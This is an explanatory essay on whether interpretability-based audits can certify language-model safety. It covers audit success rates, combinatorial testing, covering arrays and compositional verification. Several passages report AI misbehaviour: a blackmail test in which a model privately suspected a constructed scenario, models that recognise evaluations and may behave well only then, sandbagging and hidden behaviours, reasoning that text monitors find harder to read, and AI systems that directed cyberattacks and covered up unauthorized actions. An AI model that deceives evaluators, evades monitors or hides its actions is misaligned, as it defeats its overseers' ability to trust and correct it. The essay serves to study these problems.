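Planted flaws may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and interpretable part of its internal activity, whereas a flaw that develops during ordinary training may be more diffuse. Their auditor also knew there was something to find, and its ten guesses could be checked against an answer key. In a real audit, somebody would have to investigate all ten, and nobody would know when to stop looking. But the red team in the sandbagging game worked hard to defeat the auditors, so a flaw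 that arises by accident might be easier to find than one of theirs, especially if the model reasons about it in writing.

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the success rates do carry over. Before an audit, the auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the model has a hidden flaw. The audit finds such flaws 58 percent of the time, like the best tool in AuditBench, and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 4.5 percent:

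(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 0.045

If an audit succeeds at the average rate for the hardest group of models, a clean result lowers the chance that a model is flawed only to about 8 percent. To lower it to 0.1 percent, the audit would have to find more than 99 percent of flaws. A clean audit is therefore evidence of safety, but not nearly enough to certify it.

Repeating the audit has limited value. If the agent has a one in 16 chance of noticing the bias against AI regulation in any one run, the chance that 16 further runs will all miss it is still 36 percent. Repetition doesn't help at all if the method never produces the conditions for a behaviour. An SAE tool that always uses the same 50 general prompts never supplies the particular user or task that brings the behaviour out, so it can detect the behaviour only if a clue appears somewhere in those prompts.

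Inspecting neurons instead of SAE features would remove one gap in coverage, because the list of neurons does not depend on the data used to train the SAE. Cammarata reports that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In an image model whose last layer once had almost no interpretable neurons, ordinary improvements to the architecture made at least 99 percent of them easy to interpret. These figures measure how much of a model people can describe, not how often an auditor using those descriptions would find a hidden behaviour. An auditor also still has to choose which texts to use when observing the neurons.

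A harder problem for coverage is that a model may know when it is being tested. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and didn't mention any suspicion, but the natural language autoencoder produced the description "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

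Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked 16 evaluations for signs that the model suspected it was being tested, using descriptions of 50 random tokens from each response. More than 5 percent of responses showed such signs in ten of the evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model's responses never mentioned the suspicion. Two of 50 transcripts of real programming work showed the signs, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The signs became less common or stayed the same when the researchers rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. The percentages are useful for comparing tests but do not measure how strongly the model suspected anything. On the blackmail test, for example, the method detected less suspicion than the model openly expressed.

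If a model represents "this is a test" during tests and not in ordinary use, an extra feature is active in every test. Recognising a test is harmless in itself, but the model might behave well only because that feature is active along with the others. The combination that matters for safety would then be the one without it, which the auditors never saw. The blackmail transcript is a reason not to simply assume that Claude Opus 4.6 would have behaved the same if it had believed the situation was real, although it does not show that the model would have behaved worse.

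### What the laboratories now ask of interpretability

Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from the complete accounts of a model that certification would need. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had shifted over the previous year from ambitious reverse engineering to what they call pragmatic interpretability. The team now chooses problems that suit its skills and bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and it measures progress by experiment. Its members believe the approach "has already shown itself to be more promising". Their motivating example is work at Anthropic that steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from classifying its situation as a test. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, according to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, as long as they start somewhere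 promising and set themselves a time limit.

Anthropic made a similar change of priorities in December 2026, partly because people can learn less from what models write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, monitors that read activations will have to do some of the work that text monitors do now.

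Another reason is the need to explain incidents. Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was representing when it acted and what in its situation influenced the decision. Feature-level methods suit this work much better than they suit certification, because investigators already know what happened and have the transcript. They can examine the features active at that moment and ablate some of them to see whether the model would have acted differently. They don't need a complete list of features or any assumptions about untested inputs, and they can study several features together because they can tell from the incident which combination to examine.

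### An outside review of a developer's risk report

Developers also write broader risk assessments of their models, and outside groups sometimes review these assessments. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. It examines part of Anthropic's August 2026 report.

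Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version of the report. They started before Anthropic published an update on independent evaluators, and they did not have the access to information that the update describes. They expect future reviews to have different terms. Reviewers who see only a report can judge whether its conclusions follow from the evidence it presents, but they cannot look for evidence it leaves out.

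Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and says they did not alter its conclusions.

An argument that the risk of catastrophe is low can rest on the limits of a model's abilities, in which case it does not need the composition premise. If a model cannot carry out a catastrophic plan, it matters little which of its features might combine to produce one. But the argument weakens as models become more capable, and it covers only harms beyond the model's abilities. A model can give bad medical advice or write insecure code long before it could cause a catastrophe.

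Behavioural tests alone cannot fill the gap. They do test features in combination, because the whole model runs on every prompt, and in AuditBench they found more hidden behaviours than internal tools did. They are also the natural way to estimate how often a harm occurs in ordinary use. But good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of safety if the model recognises tests or hides its abilities. Internal evidence is most valuable in these cases, because it can show that the model recognised the test and that its good behaviour therefore deserves less weight. Finding no sign of this still doesn't prove the model is safe, since the search may have missed it.

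The table orders claims about a model roughly from weakest to strongest. "Harm" stands for whatever behaviour the auditor is concerned about.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Whether a feature audit supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents a certain concept | A feature that is active when the concept is present and seldom otherwise | Yes, if the dictionary contains the feature |
| A feature contributed to a particular output | Ablation or steering on that prompt, compared with the same change to random features | Yes, for that prompt, though backup features can hide a contribution |
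| The model has a particular hidden behaviour | A clue about where to look, and prompts that bring the behaviour out | In part: features can supply the clue, but prompting has to confirm it |
| Harm is rare in ordinary use | A random sample of realistic use, large enough to give a useful bound | No, though it can show whether the model mistook the sample for a test |
| The risk of catastrophe is low | Evidence about the model's capabilities, safeguards and monitoring, and about its behaviour | Only as one part of a wider argument |
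| The model has no hidden behaviour of a stated kind | A search known to find nearly all such behaviours, including ones that nobody planted | No: success rates on planted behaviours are far too low |
| No input in a stated range will lead to harm | Grounds for all four premises, including one that covers every combination of features that can occur | No: checking features one at a time leaves the composition premise unsupported |

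## Testing combinations when there are too many to test

An auditor who doubts the composition premise could try testing combinations directly. The largest dictionary in *Scaling Monosemanticity* has 33,554,432 features, which form about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ pairs and 6.3 × 10²¹ triples. At a million tests per second, testing every pair would take about 18 years, and testing every triple about 200 million years. Leaving out the features never active in the researchers' sample would cut the time for pairs to about two years, but testing the remaining triples would still take millions of years.

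Software engineers have the same problem with programs that have many settings, and they have found a partial solution.

### Covering many combinations with one test

Each test of a program chooses an option for every setting, so it covers many pairs of options at once. *Combinatorial Testing* (Bryce, Lei and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of an online shop with three types of login, three kinds of membership, three discounts and three shipping speeds. There are 81 possible orders, but nine well-chosen ones contain every pair of options. Nine is the minimum, because there are 54 pairs and each order contains six. The reduction is greater for larger systems. Twenty settings with five options each have about 95 trillion combinations, but as few as 45 tests can cover all the pairs.

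A set of tests like this is called a covering array. The smallest useful one for features that are either on or off has four tests for three features:

| Test | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | on | on | off |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | off | on | on |

Whichever two features one picks, all four of their joint settings appear somewhere in the table.

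Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, give the exact minimum for any number of on-off features, which several mathematicians, including Katona and the pair Kleitman and Spencer, found independently around 1970. For k features, it is the smallest n for which

(the number of ways to choose ⌈n/2⌉ things from n − 1) ≥ k

where ⌈n/2⌉ is half of n, rounded up. There are 37,442,160 ways to choose 15 things from 28, but only 20,058,300 ways to choose 14 from 27. If auditors could switch the 33,554,432 features on and off as they liked, 29 tests would therefore cover every setting of every pair, and 28 would not.

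Twenty-nine tests are enough if the first turns every feature off and each feature is on in exactly 15 of the other 28, with no two features on in the same 15 tests. Any two features are then both off in the first test and both on in at least two of the others, because 15 + 15 is two more than 28. Each is also on in some test where the other is off, because their sets of 15 tests are different but the same size.

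Larger groups need more tests, but still surprisingly few. Suppose the auditor switches every feature on or off at random in each of n tests. Lawrence and colleagues show that the chance of missing some setting of some group of t features is at most

2ᵗ × (the number of groups of t features) × (1 − 1/2ᵗ)ⁿ

Once this number falls below 1, at least one set of n tests must cover every combination. For this dictionary, that happens at 392 tests for triples and 6,449 for groups of six.

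### How many factors it takes to make software fail

Covering all pairs helps only if most failures involve one or two factors. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, imagine a microwave oven that fails when the power is on high and the timer is set to 20 minutes. Testing all pairs of settings would reveal this fault. To find out how many factors real faults involve, they studied 329 error reports from a NASA system for managing scientific data. Bryce and colleagues list the results alongside those for four other kinds of software. The table shows the percentage of faults that testers could trigger by combining at most a given number of factors.

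| Software | 1 factor | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 | Up to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |

No fault needed more than six factors to trigger it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Kuhn works, has since found the same limit in thousands of failure reports, according to NIST's *Our Research Program*. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule. It describes tests of all four-way to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", but adds that they are not guaranteed to find every defect.

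The rule is based on failures that somebody noticed and could explain. For the medical devices, only 109 of 342 recall reports contained enough information to count the factors. A fault that needed ten conditions would occur rarely and be hard to diagnose, so it might never enter the data.

There are also reasons to doubt that the rule carries over to language models. Kuhn and colleagues limit their argument to software whose variables have a few distinct values and whose behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events. A feature's strength varies continuously, and a model's answer depends on a long sequence of tokens. Programmers tend to write instructions that check only a few conditions at a time, whereas a layer of a neural network adds up contributions from hundreds of features. In the earlier experiments on refusal, a large effect required ablating or steering dozens of features,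 so a limit of six would be surprising.

### Why features are harder to test than settings

In the 29-test scheme, each test after the first would have about 18 million features on at once, whereas Claude 3 Sonnet had fewer than 300 active per token. Someone testing a shop's software can choose each setting separately, but a prompt determines all of a model's features together. An auditor could force features on by steering, but turning on millions at once would put the model in a state that no prompt could produce.

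Realistic tests therefore have few features active, and each one covers far fewer combinations. With 100 active features, a test contains 4,950 active pairs. Even if no pair ever appeared twice, covering them all would take about 114 billion tests:

| Size of group | Groups in the dictionary | Tests needed if auditors could set features freely | Tests needed with 100 features active in each |
|---|---|---|---|
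| 2 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 29 | at least 1.1 × 10¹¹ |
| 3 | 6.3 × 10²¹ | at most 392 | at least 3.9 × 10¹⁶ |
| 6 | 2.0 × 10⁴² | at most 6,449 | at least 1.7 × 10³³ |

Testing pairs is more feasible than the figure suggests, because every token counts as a test and developers train models on trillions of tokens. But many of these tests are repeats, because common pairs occur constantly in real text. If 300 of about 12 million working features are active on each token, the average feature is active on one token in 40,000. Two unrelated features of average frequency would then occur together about once in 1.6 billion tokens, and three about once in 64 trillion. Rarer features would occur together much less often.

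Many pairs of features may never occur. That would make the composition premise easier to establish, since it only has to cover combinations that can occur. But an auditor who has never seen a pair can't tell whether no prompt can produce it or whether nobody has written the right prompt yet.

An auditor can also test a harmful pair and miss the harm. Bryce and colleagues discuss the oracle problem in software testing, which is that somebody has to know the right result for each test. Crashes are obvious, but wrong answers can go unnoticed. A language model rarely crashes, so a person or another model has to judge each answer. Other active features can also hide the harm. If a harmful pair appears with features that cause refusal, the answer will look safe even though the pair could cause harm without those features.

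### Predicting failures from the angles between concepts

Auditors can test only a tiny share of the combinations, so their choice matters. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to predict which combinations of concepts a model will handle badly without running it on those combinations. They start from interference between overlapping directions. In theory, a perfect decoder could separate a few overlapping features exactly without noise. Lu and colleagues suppose that a model's later layers decode imperfectly, and therefore that the model has more trouble combining concepts whose directions are close together.

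Their measure is called compositional interference (CI). It uses the cosine similarity of two directions, ignoring the sign. For a set S of directions a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on,

CI = the largest value, over every i in S, of (1/|S|) × (the sum of |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)| over every other j in S)

CI is based on the direction that overlaps most with the rest. Suppose concepts 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.5, concepts 1 and 3 a similarity of 0.1, and concepts 2 and 3 a similarity of 0.3. The overlaps add up to 0.6 for concept 1, 0.8 for concept 2 and 0.4 for concept 3. The largest total is 0.8, so CI is 0.8/3, or about 0.27.

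The directions come from the model's activations on text that contains the separate concepts, not from an SAE. Measuring 1,000 concepts is therefore enough to make predictions about all 499,500 pairs. The activations also reflect irrelevant things, such as the format of the prompt. In their experiments on language models, the researchers reduce this effect by sorting the activations into clusters and subtracting each cluster's average.

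Lu and colleagues tested CI on three tasks. In SCAN, a benchmark of artificial commands, small models learn to turn instructions such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The researchers trained models of several sizes on 4 to 80 percent of the distinct commands in the training set and tested them on new commands.

The second task used two-step questions, such as "In what year was the author of *1984* born?" Answering this requires identifying George Orwell as the author and then recalling his birth year. The researchers kept only questions whose two parts the model could answer separately, so any remaining error came from combining them.

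In the third task, models had to recall facts in ten languages other than English. Lu and colleagues treated this as combining a fact with a language. They took the direction for the fact from the English version of the question and a set of directions for the language from ordinary text, so they could make a prediction without translating the question.

For each task, they ranked the combinations from highest to lowest CI and scored the ranking by how concentrated the model's failures were near the top. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the same as the failure rate. The table shows some of their results.

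| Task and model | Random ranking | Ranking by CI |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, 12-dimensional model trained on 4% of commands | 0.297 | 0.459 |
| SCAN, 32-dimensional model trained on 16% of commands | 0.017 | 0.026 |
| Two-step questions, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.784 | 0.873 |
| Two-step questions, OLMo-7B | 0.786 | 0.836 |
| Two-step questions, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.603 | 0.699 |
| Facts in Dutch, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.219 | 0.419 |
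| Facts in Korean, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.710 | 0.769 |
| Facts in Chinese, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.237 | 0.226 |

CI did better than chance in almost every case. For fact recall, it beat a random ranking in all ten languages with Llama-3.2-3B and in 19 of 20 cases with two other models. The exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B. Lu and colleagues suggest that this model, which was trained on a lot of Chinese text, may store some facts directly in Chinese and so have nothing to combine.

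On SCAN, the researchers could check whether CI merely reflects what was common in the training data. In 11 of 13 settings, CI was more closely related to success than either how often the concepts occurred or how often they occurred together. The researchers also trained 75 models on the same data from different random starting points, and used each model's CI ranking to predict the failures of all the others. For each model, they ordered the 75 rankings from worst to best at predicting its failures. The model's own ranking came 42nd on average, compared with 38th by chance. The difference is statistically significant but small, so most of what CI picks up seems to be shared by models trained on the same data.

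CI only weakly predicts whether a model will answer a single question correctly. Its correlation with a correct answer was −0.21 for two-step questions in Llama-3.2-3B, and between −0.08 and −0.29 for facts in the ten languages. A low CI also doesn't show that a combination is safe from error. Llama-3.2-3B failed on 78 percent of the two-step questions, so any half of them, including the half with the lowest CI, must contain more failures than correct answers.

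The method also depends on subtracting the cluster averages. Without that step, the correlation for two-step questions changed sign, to +0.18, and the ranking did slightly worse than chance. The researchers chose which layer to use by checking predictions against a sample of the model's actual results, so an auditor would have to test some combinations before using CI to choose the rest.

### Whether the method would find harmful combinations

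Adversarial Concept Search predicts when a model will be unable to do what it is asked. Lu and colleagues did not test harmful behaviour, which often depends on the model succeeding at the task. If a dangerous task requires several ordinary skills, the model is dangerous when it combines them well. An auditor who tested only the combinations with the highest CI might therefore be testing the ones the model is least able to misuse.

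The method may be better suited to finding weak safeguards. Claude 3.5 Haiku connected bleach with ammonia in time to refuse, but did not put the pieces of the word puzzle together soon enough. If overlapping directions make a model less reliable at recognizing such combinations, a high CI could indicate dangerous ones that the model fails to notice.

The experiment on languages suggests a way to test this. Researchers could take harmful requests that a model refuses in English, measure the interference (CI) between each request and another language, and see whether refusals fail more often where CI is high. They could repeat the test with fiction or computer code in place of the other language. Even a positive result would apply only to safeguards that depend on recognising a combination. CI measures how much directions overlap, so it would not detect a feature whose direction is at right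 angles to the others, though such a feature can still suppress refusal through the later layers.

### Other ways to choose what to test

Attribution graphs can also supply candidates, since features that feed into the same later feature are worth testing together. If a graph contains 50 important features, they form only 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. The prompt has already activated these features, so an auditor can keep or ablate each one freely, which makes covering arrays useful again. By the formulas above, nine tests cover every setting of every pair, and at most 90 cover every setting of every triple. Random subsets also work well at this scale. The 384 subsets that Ma and colleagues drew for each group of 16 features almost certainly covered every setting of every four features.

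This approach finds combinations among the features that one prompt activates, but a graph omits inactive features, including suppressed safeguards and backups. The auditor needs another prompt to test a combination that the first does not activate.

Gaps in training data are another source of combinations to test. NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* explains that testing AI differs from testing ordinary software because AI systems depend on data and have a very large number of possible inputs. Chandrasekaran, Lanus and colleagues (2024) review ways to measure which combinations a data set contains. A NIST talk published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives an example with data from two parts of California. A model trained on the larger southern data set did worse on the northern one, while a model trained on the northern data did equally well on both. About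 12 percent of the pairs in the northern data were missing from the southern data, but only 2 percent of the pairs in the southern data were missing from the northern data.

Counting missing combinations does not always work so well. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* that an uneven mix of combinations could improve or worsen a model's performance, and that adding data did not necessarily help. Their pilot study used older machine learning methods rather than language models.

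Auditors can also combine properties of the prompts instead of features inside the model. *ASTRAL* (2025) combines categories of harm with writing styles and persuasion techniques, and there are few enough combinations to cover systematically. Adding more properties soon makes the list too long, so *STELLAR* (2026) searches for failures instead, and compares the results with random search and with tests that cover interactions of up to four properties. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that earlier combinatorial tests of neural networks aimed for variety and coverage, and did not model how interactions affect behaviour.

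Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, use a model's activations to judge whether a set of test prompts is varied enough. They record the activations on a small sample of harmful prompts and find the few directions along which the activations vary most. They then measure how thoroughly the test prompts activate these directions, both separately and in combination. This leaves far fewer combinations to cover, since ten directions have only 45 pairs. Near-duplicates and harmless prompts add little to the score, as they should in a test of refusal. But because the directions come from prompts that people already recognise as harmful, a new combination of harmless features might not activate any of them.

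An automated search can also test combinations that nobody thought to list. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) describes a program that generates test cases to find unsafe patterns in how AI agents use tools. The program generated 1,000 cases for each of two environments. As the researchers used more of these cases, they found a wider range of unsafe patterns that escaped safety rules derived from existing benchmarks, but the gains became smaller with each increase. The paper concludes that complete coverage is unattainable in practice.

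Diminishing gains may mean that few unsafe patterns remain, or only that the program has run out of the kinds of case it tends to generate. But a single harmful answer from features that each passed a separate test shows that the composition premise is false for that model, however many features took part.

### What a clean set of tests would establish

Suppose an auditor takes the 50 features from the attribution graph, runs a covering array for triples on each of 1,000 prompts, and finds no harmful answers. If the auditor judged every answer correctly, the tests rule out any setting of one, two or three of those features that would cause harm on one of those prompts regardless of how the other features were set.

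The tests could still have missed a harm that needs four features, or a harm from three features that a fourth happened to block whenever the three appeared together. To rule out harm from every combination of the 50 features, the auditor would have to know that no interaction among more than three features matters. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that testers of ordinary software can never know this in advance. They recommend relying on the record of similar systems, but nobody has compiled such a record for features in language models.

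Random sampling avoids the need to choose an order, but it bounds only how common harmful pairs could be. Suppose an auditor could draw a million pairs at random from the whole dictionary, test each one on a prompt that activates it, and find no harm. The auditor could then say with 95 percent confidence that no more than about three pairs in a million would cause harm in such a test. In a dictionary of this size, that would still allow about 1.7 billion harmful pairs.

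## When checks on parts can prove something about the whole

Tests cover only the combinations that an auditor tries. A proof can cover the rest, but it needs a fact about how the parts combine, such as a limit on how strongly features can interact. Engineers have worked out when checks on separate parts of a program guarantee something about the whole program, and researchers have begun to apply the same methods to neural networks.

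### Adding up small effects

Suppose 50 features can be active at once, and a harmful answer appears only if a score that starts at 0 reaches 2. If the features' effects on the score add up and none can raise it by more than 0.01, all 50 together can raise it by at most 0.5. The auditor has then proved that no combination of these features is harmful, using only the limit on each feature's effect and the fact that the effects add up.

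If features also interact in pairs, the auditor has to limit those interactions too. Fifty features form 1,225 pairs. Suppose that no pair's interaction can exceed 0.001, a tenth of the limit for a single feature. The pairs can still add up to 1.225, more than twice as much as the single features. The total of 1.725 is below 2, so the guarantee survives, but only if the auditor can prove that larger groups don't interact. The table shows what larger groups could add if the limit fell tenfold with each extra feature:

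| Size of group | Number of groups | Limit for each group | Most they can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1,225 | 0.001 | 1.225 |
| 3 | 19,600 | 0.0001 | 1.96 |
| 4 | 230,300 | 0.00001 | 2.303 |

Groups of three push the total past 2, and groups of every size together could add about 11.6. If the limit fell a hundredfold with each extra feature instead, the total for all sizes would be only about 0.64. The auditor can therefore allow some interactions, but needs a proof that they shrink fast enough to offset the growing number of groups. More active features make this harder. With 300, roughly the number active on a token in Claude 3 Sonnet, the limits in the first two rows would allow 3 from single features and about 45 from pairs.

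These totals assume that every effect pushes the score in the same direction. If each effect were at its limit but pushed up or down at random, the single features and pairs would typically change the score by about 0.08 instead of 1.725. A certificate can't rely on effects cancelling out, because an attacker might find a prompt on which they all push the same way. Ma and colleagues' measurements of additivity can't supply the limits either, because they are averages and an attacker might find a prompt that exceeds them.

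### Contracts between components

Many systems have parts that interact strongly, and adding up small effects is no help with them. Engineers can instead give each part a contract, which states what the part guarantees provided that its surroundings meet certain assumptions. They call this approach assume-guarantee reasoning. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) writes a contract as ⟨A, M, P⟩, where M is the component, A is what it assumes and P is the property it guarantees. For two components that run one after the other, the rule is:

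If ⟨A, M₁, B⟩ and ⟨B, M₂, C⟩ both hold, then ⟨A, M₁ followed by M₂, C⟩ holds.

B is both what the first component guarantees and what the second assumes. If each component has 100 possible states, the pair has 10,000 joint states, but an auditor with a suitable B has to examine only 100 states per component. The components still interact, but B describes everything about the first that affects the second.

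For example, suppose a program keeps its data in ten buckets, numbered 0 to 9. One function chooses a bucket by dividing a number by the count of buckets and taking the remainder. Its contract is that if the count isn't zero, the result will be smaller than the count. A second function opens the chosen bucket and assumes its number is below 10. The program always gives the first function a count of 10, so the result always meets the second function's assumption, and the program never looks for a bucket that doesn't exist.

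Now suppose that a programmer reduces the storage to eight buckets but forgets to change the count. The second function then needs a number below 8, but the first can still return 8 or 9. Each function still meets its own contract, so an auditor who checked them separately would miss the mistake. The auditor would find it by checking whether the first function's contract guarantees what the second's requires.

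The ten-bucket program simplifies one that Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) verified in *End-to-end Compositional Verification of Program Safety through Verified and Verifying Compilation*. They wrote one part in C and the other in Owlang, a small language modelled on Rust, whose compiler rules out some memory errors. The two parts call each other, so neither simply comes first. The researchers proved each part safe separately, and also proved that the compilers preserve safety when they translate the parts into low-level code. Together, these proofs showed that the combined program was safe. The researchers checked the whole argument by computer, using the Rocq theorem prover.

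This result requires each part to guarantee what the other assumes. It also requires an exact definition of safety, which here means that the program never does anything undefined, such as dividing by zero.

*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) identifies finding suitable assumptions and guarantees as the main challenge. B's guarantee must be strong enough to make the second contract provable, but not so strong that the first becomes unprovable.

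### Secure against each mechanism but not both

To save time, a processor often predicts what a program will do next and starts that work before it can check the prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small fast memory. An attacker can sometimes use these traces to work out secret data.

Fabian, Guarnieri and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics*, describe a leak that needs two wrong guesses. A program stores the location of a secret and then replaces it with the location of some public data. Next comes an instruction to read whatever is at the stored location, but the program is supposed to skip it. The processor may wrongly guess that the program will carry out the read, or that the replacement doesn't affect the read:

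| Wrong guess about skipping the read | Wrong guess about the replacement | What the processor reads |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | nothing |
| yes | no | public data |
| no | yes | nothing |
| yes | yes | the secret |

An auditor who considered one kind of guess at a time would find the program secure against each. But the first finding depends on the replacement having taken effect, and the second depends on the processor skipping the read. Each kind of wrong guess breaks the condition that the other finding depends on, so the two findings together don't guarantee that the program is secure.

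Fabian and colleagues solve this by combining mathematical descriptions of the mechanisms, instead of the verdicts, and then analysing the program under the combined description. They prove that if the separate descriptions meet certain conditions, a program that is secure under the combined description is secure under each separate one. The table shows that a program can be secure under each separate description but not under the combined one. They built 18 combinations from five separate descriptions.

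This guarantee requires the auditor to include every mechanism the processor uses. Fabian and colleagues acknowledge that nobody precisely understands all the mechanisms in current processors, and researchers keep discovering new ones. Feature audits have the same problem, since a proof about listed features does not cover interactions with a feature missing from the list.

### Verifying neural networks in pieces

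A neural network verifier takes a network, a range of inputs and a property of the outputs. It tries either to prove that the property holds for every input in the range or to find a counterexample. A typical property is that an image classifier keeps the same label as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount.

Many verifiers compute a range for each number in the network, layer by layer. These ranges must include every possible value, but they can be much too wide. For example, if a and b are always equal and both lie between 0 and 1, a − b is always 0, but a verifier that treats them separately computes a range from −1 to 1. Verifiers can reduce such errors by tracking how the numbers are related or by dividing the inputs into smaller ranges, but both methods take more computing power.

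Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the current state of the field in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But parameter count alone is a poor guide to difficulty, since one network with up to 67 million parameters had only two inputs. The networks in the vision transformer benchmark, which are related in design to language models, had at most 76,000 parameters. The only network that classified sentences had about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs.

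Rounding also complicates the guarantee. Many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues note that a borderline counterexample may be valid on one computer and not on another. A proof for a deployed model would have to allow for rounding on the hardware that runs it.

*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which two leading verifiers ran out of memory on image networks with more than nine blocks of layers. The paper's own method cuts a network into pieces and looks for contracts that fit together.

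They illustrate it with a small network that has two inputs, one between −2 and 2 and the other between −1 and 1. The aim is to prove that the first output is always larger than the second. The method cuts the network in half and looks for limits on the two numbers that pass between the halves:

| Step | First number | Second number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious limits from the verifier | −5 to 5 | −10 to 10 | true of the first half, but too wide for the second |
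| Values seen in sample runs | −2 to 2 | −4 to 4 | probably too narrow, since samples can miss extremes |
| A guess in between | −3 to 3 | −5 to 5 | the verifier can't prove it for the first half |
| Limits that the verifier can prove | −4 to 4 | −7 to 7 | true of the first half and narrow enough for the second |

The last row supplies the B in the assume-guarantee rule, so the property holds for the whole network. Duong and colleagues' method verified nearly seven times as many problems as other leading verifiers in tests on seven networks and 140 properties.

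### Contracts for the layers of a language model

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) use verifiers to check SAEs and transcoders for GPT-2 and several newer language models with up to about two billion parameters. They show that a small change in wording can change which features are most active. They replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and compared GPT-2's 20 strongest SAE features before and after. In the worst layer, only 27 percent of the features on either list were on both.

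The researchers then tried to prove a limit on how far an SAE's reconstruction of an activation can be from the original. The limit covers a continuous range of activations around a sentence, including those produced by swapping in synonyms. For GPT-2, the gaps were substantial and grew in later layers. When the researchers retrained the layer 6 SAE to make it easier to verify, the limit they could prove fell by about 90 percent.

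Even after retraining, they could prove that only two or three of the 20 strongest features would stay among the strongest throughout the range. The cause may be the model itself rather than the SAE, since GPT-2's next-token prediction changed in 21 percent of the tests that swapped in a single synonym.

Ladner and Althoff hope to extend these results to a whole language model by chaining contracts. For each block of layers, a verifier would assume a range of inputs and prove a range for the outputs. If every output range fitted inside the next block's assumed input range, the guarantees would cover the whole model. For now the ranges don't fit. At layer 6 of GPT-2, for example, the assumed range is about five times too small. The researchers suggest using more computing power, widening the assumed ranges or retraining parts of the model.

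A finished chain would prove that the dictionaries describe the activations accurately for variations on one sentence. Ladner and Althoff warn that even then a dictionary might have no feature for something unsafe. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also extends findings about attention from a single input to a limited range of changes to that input. The coverage premise requires much more, because an attacker's prompt can be unlike any sentence the auditors chose.

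### Proofs built from explanations of a model

A proof can cover every input if the model is small enough. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to try them all, but the researchers wanted to know whether understanding how a model works would allow a shorter proof of its accuracy.

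The models have a simple mechanism. They pay about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, so the largest of the four dominates, and they copy it to the output. The researchers used this explanation and the structure of the models to write proofs of different lengths:

| Method of proof | Accuracy proved, on average | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
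| Run the model on every input | 99.92% | 141 trillion |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Also simplify one component, with a careful limit on the error | 63.3% | 2 million |
| Make the same simplification, with a cruder limit on the error | 0.0003% | 2 million |

The second method depends on a proven limit on interactions. An input can contain up to two numbers besides the largest and the last. Gross and colleagues prove that if the model answers correctly whenever only one of those two is present, whether once or repeatedly, it also answers correctly when both are. An auditor can therefore skip most combinations without assuming that they are harmless.

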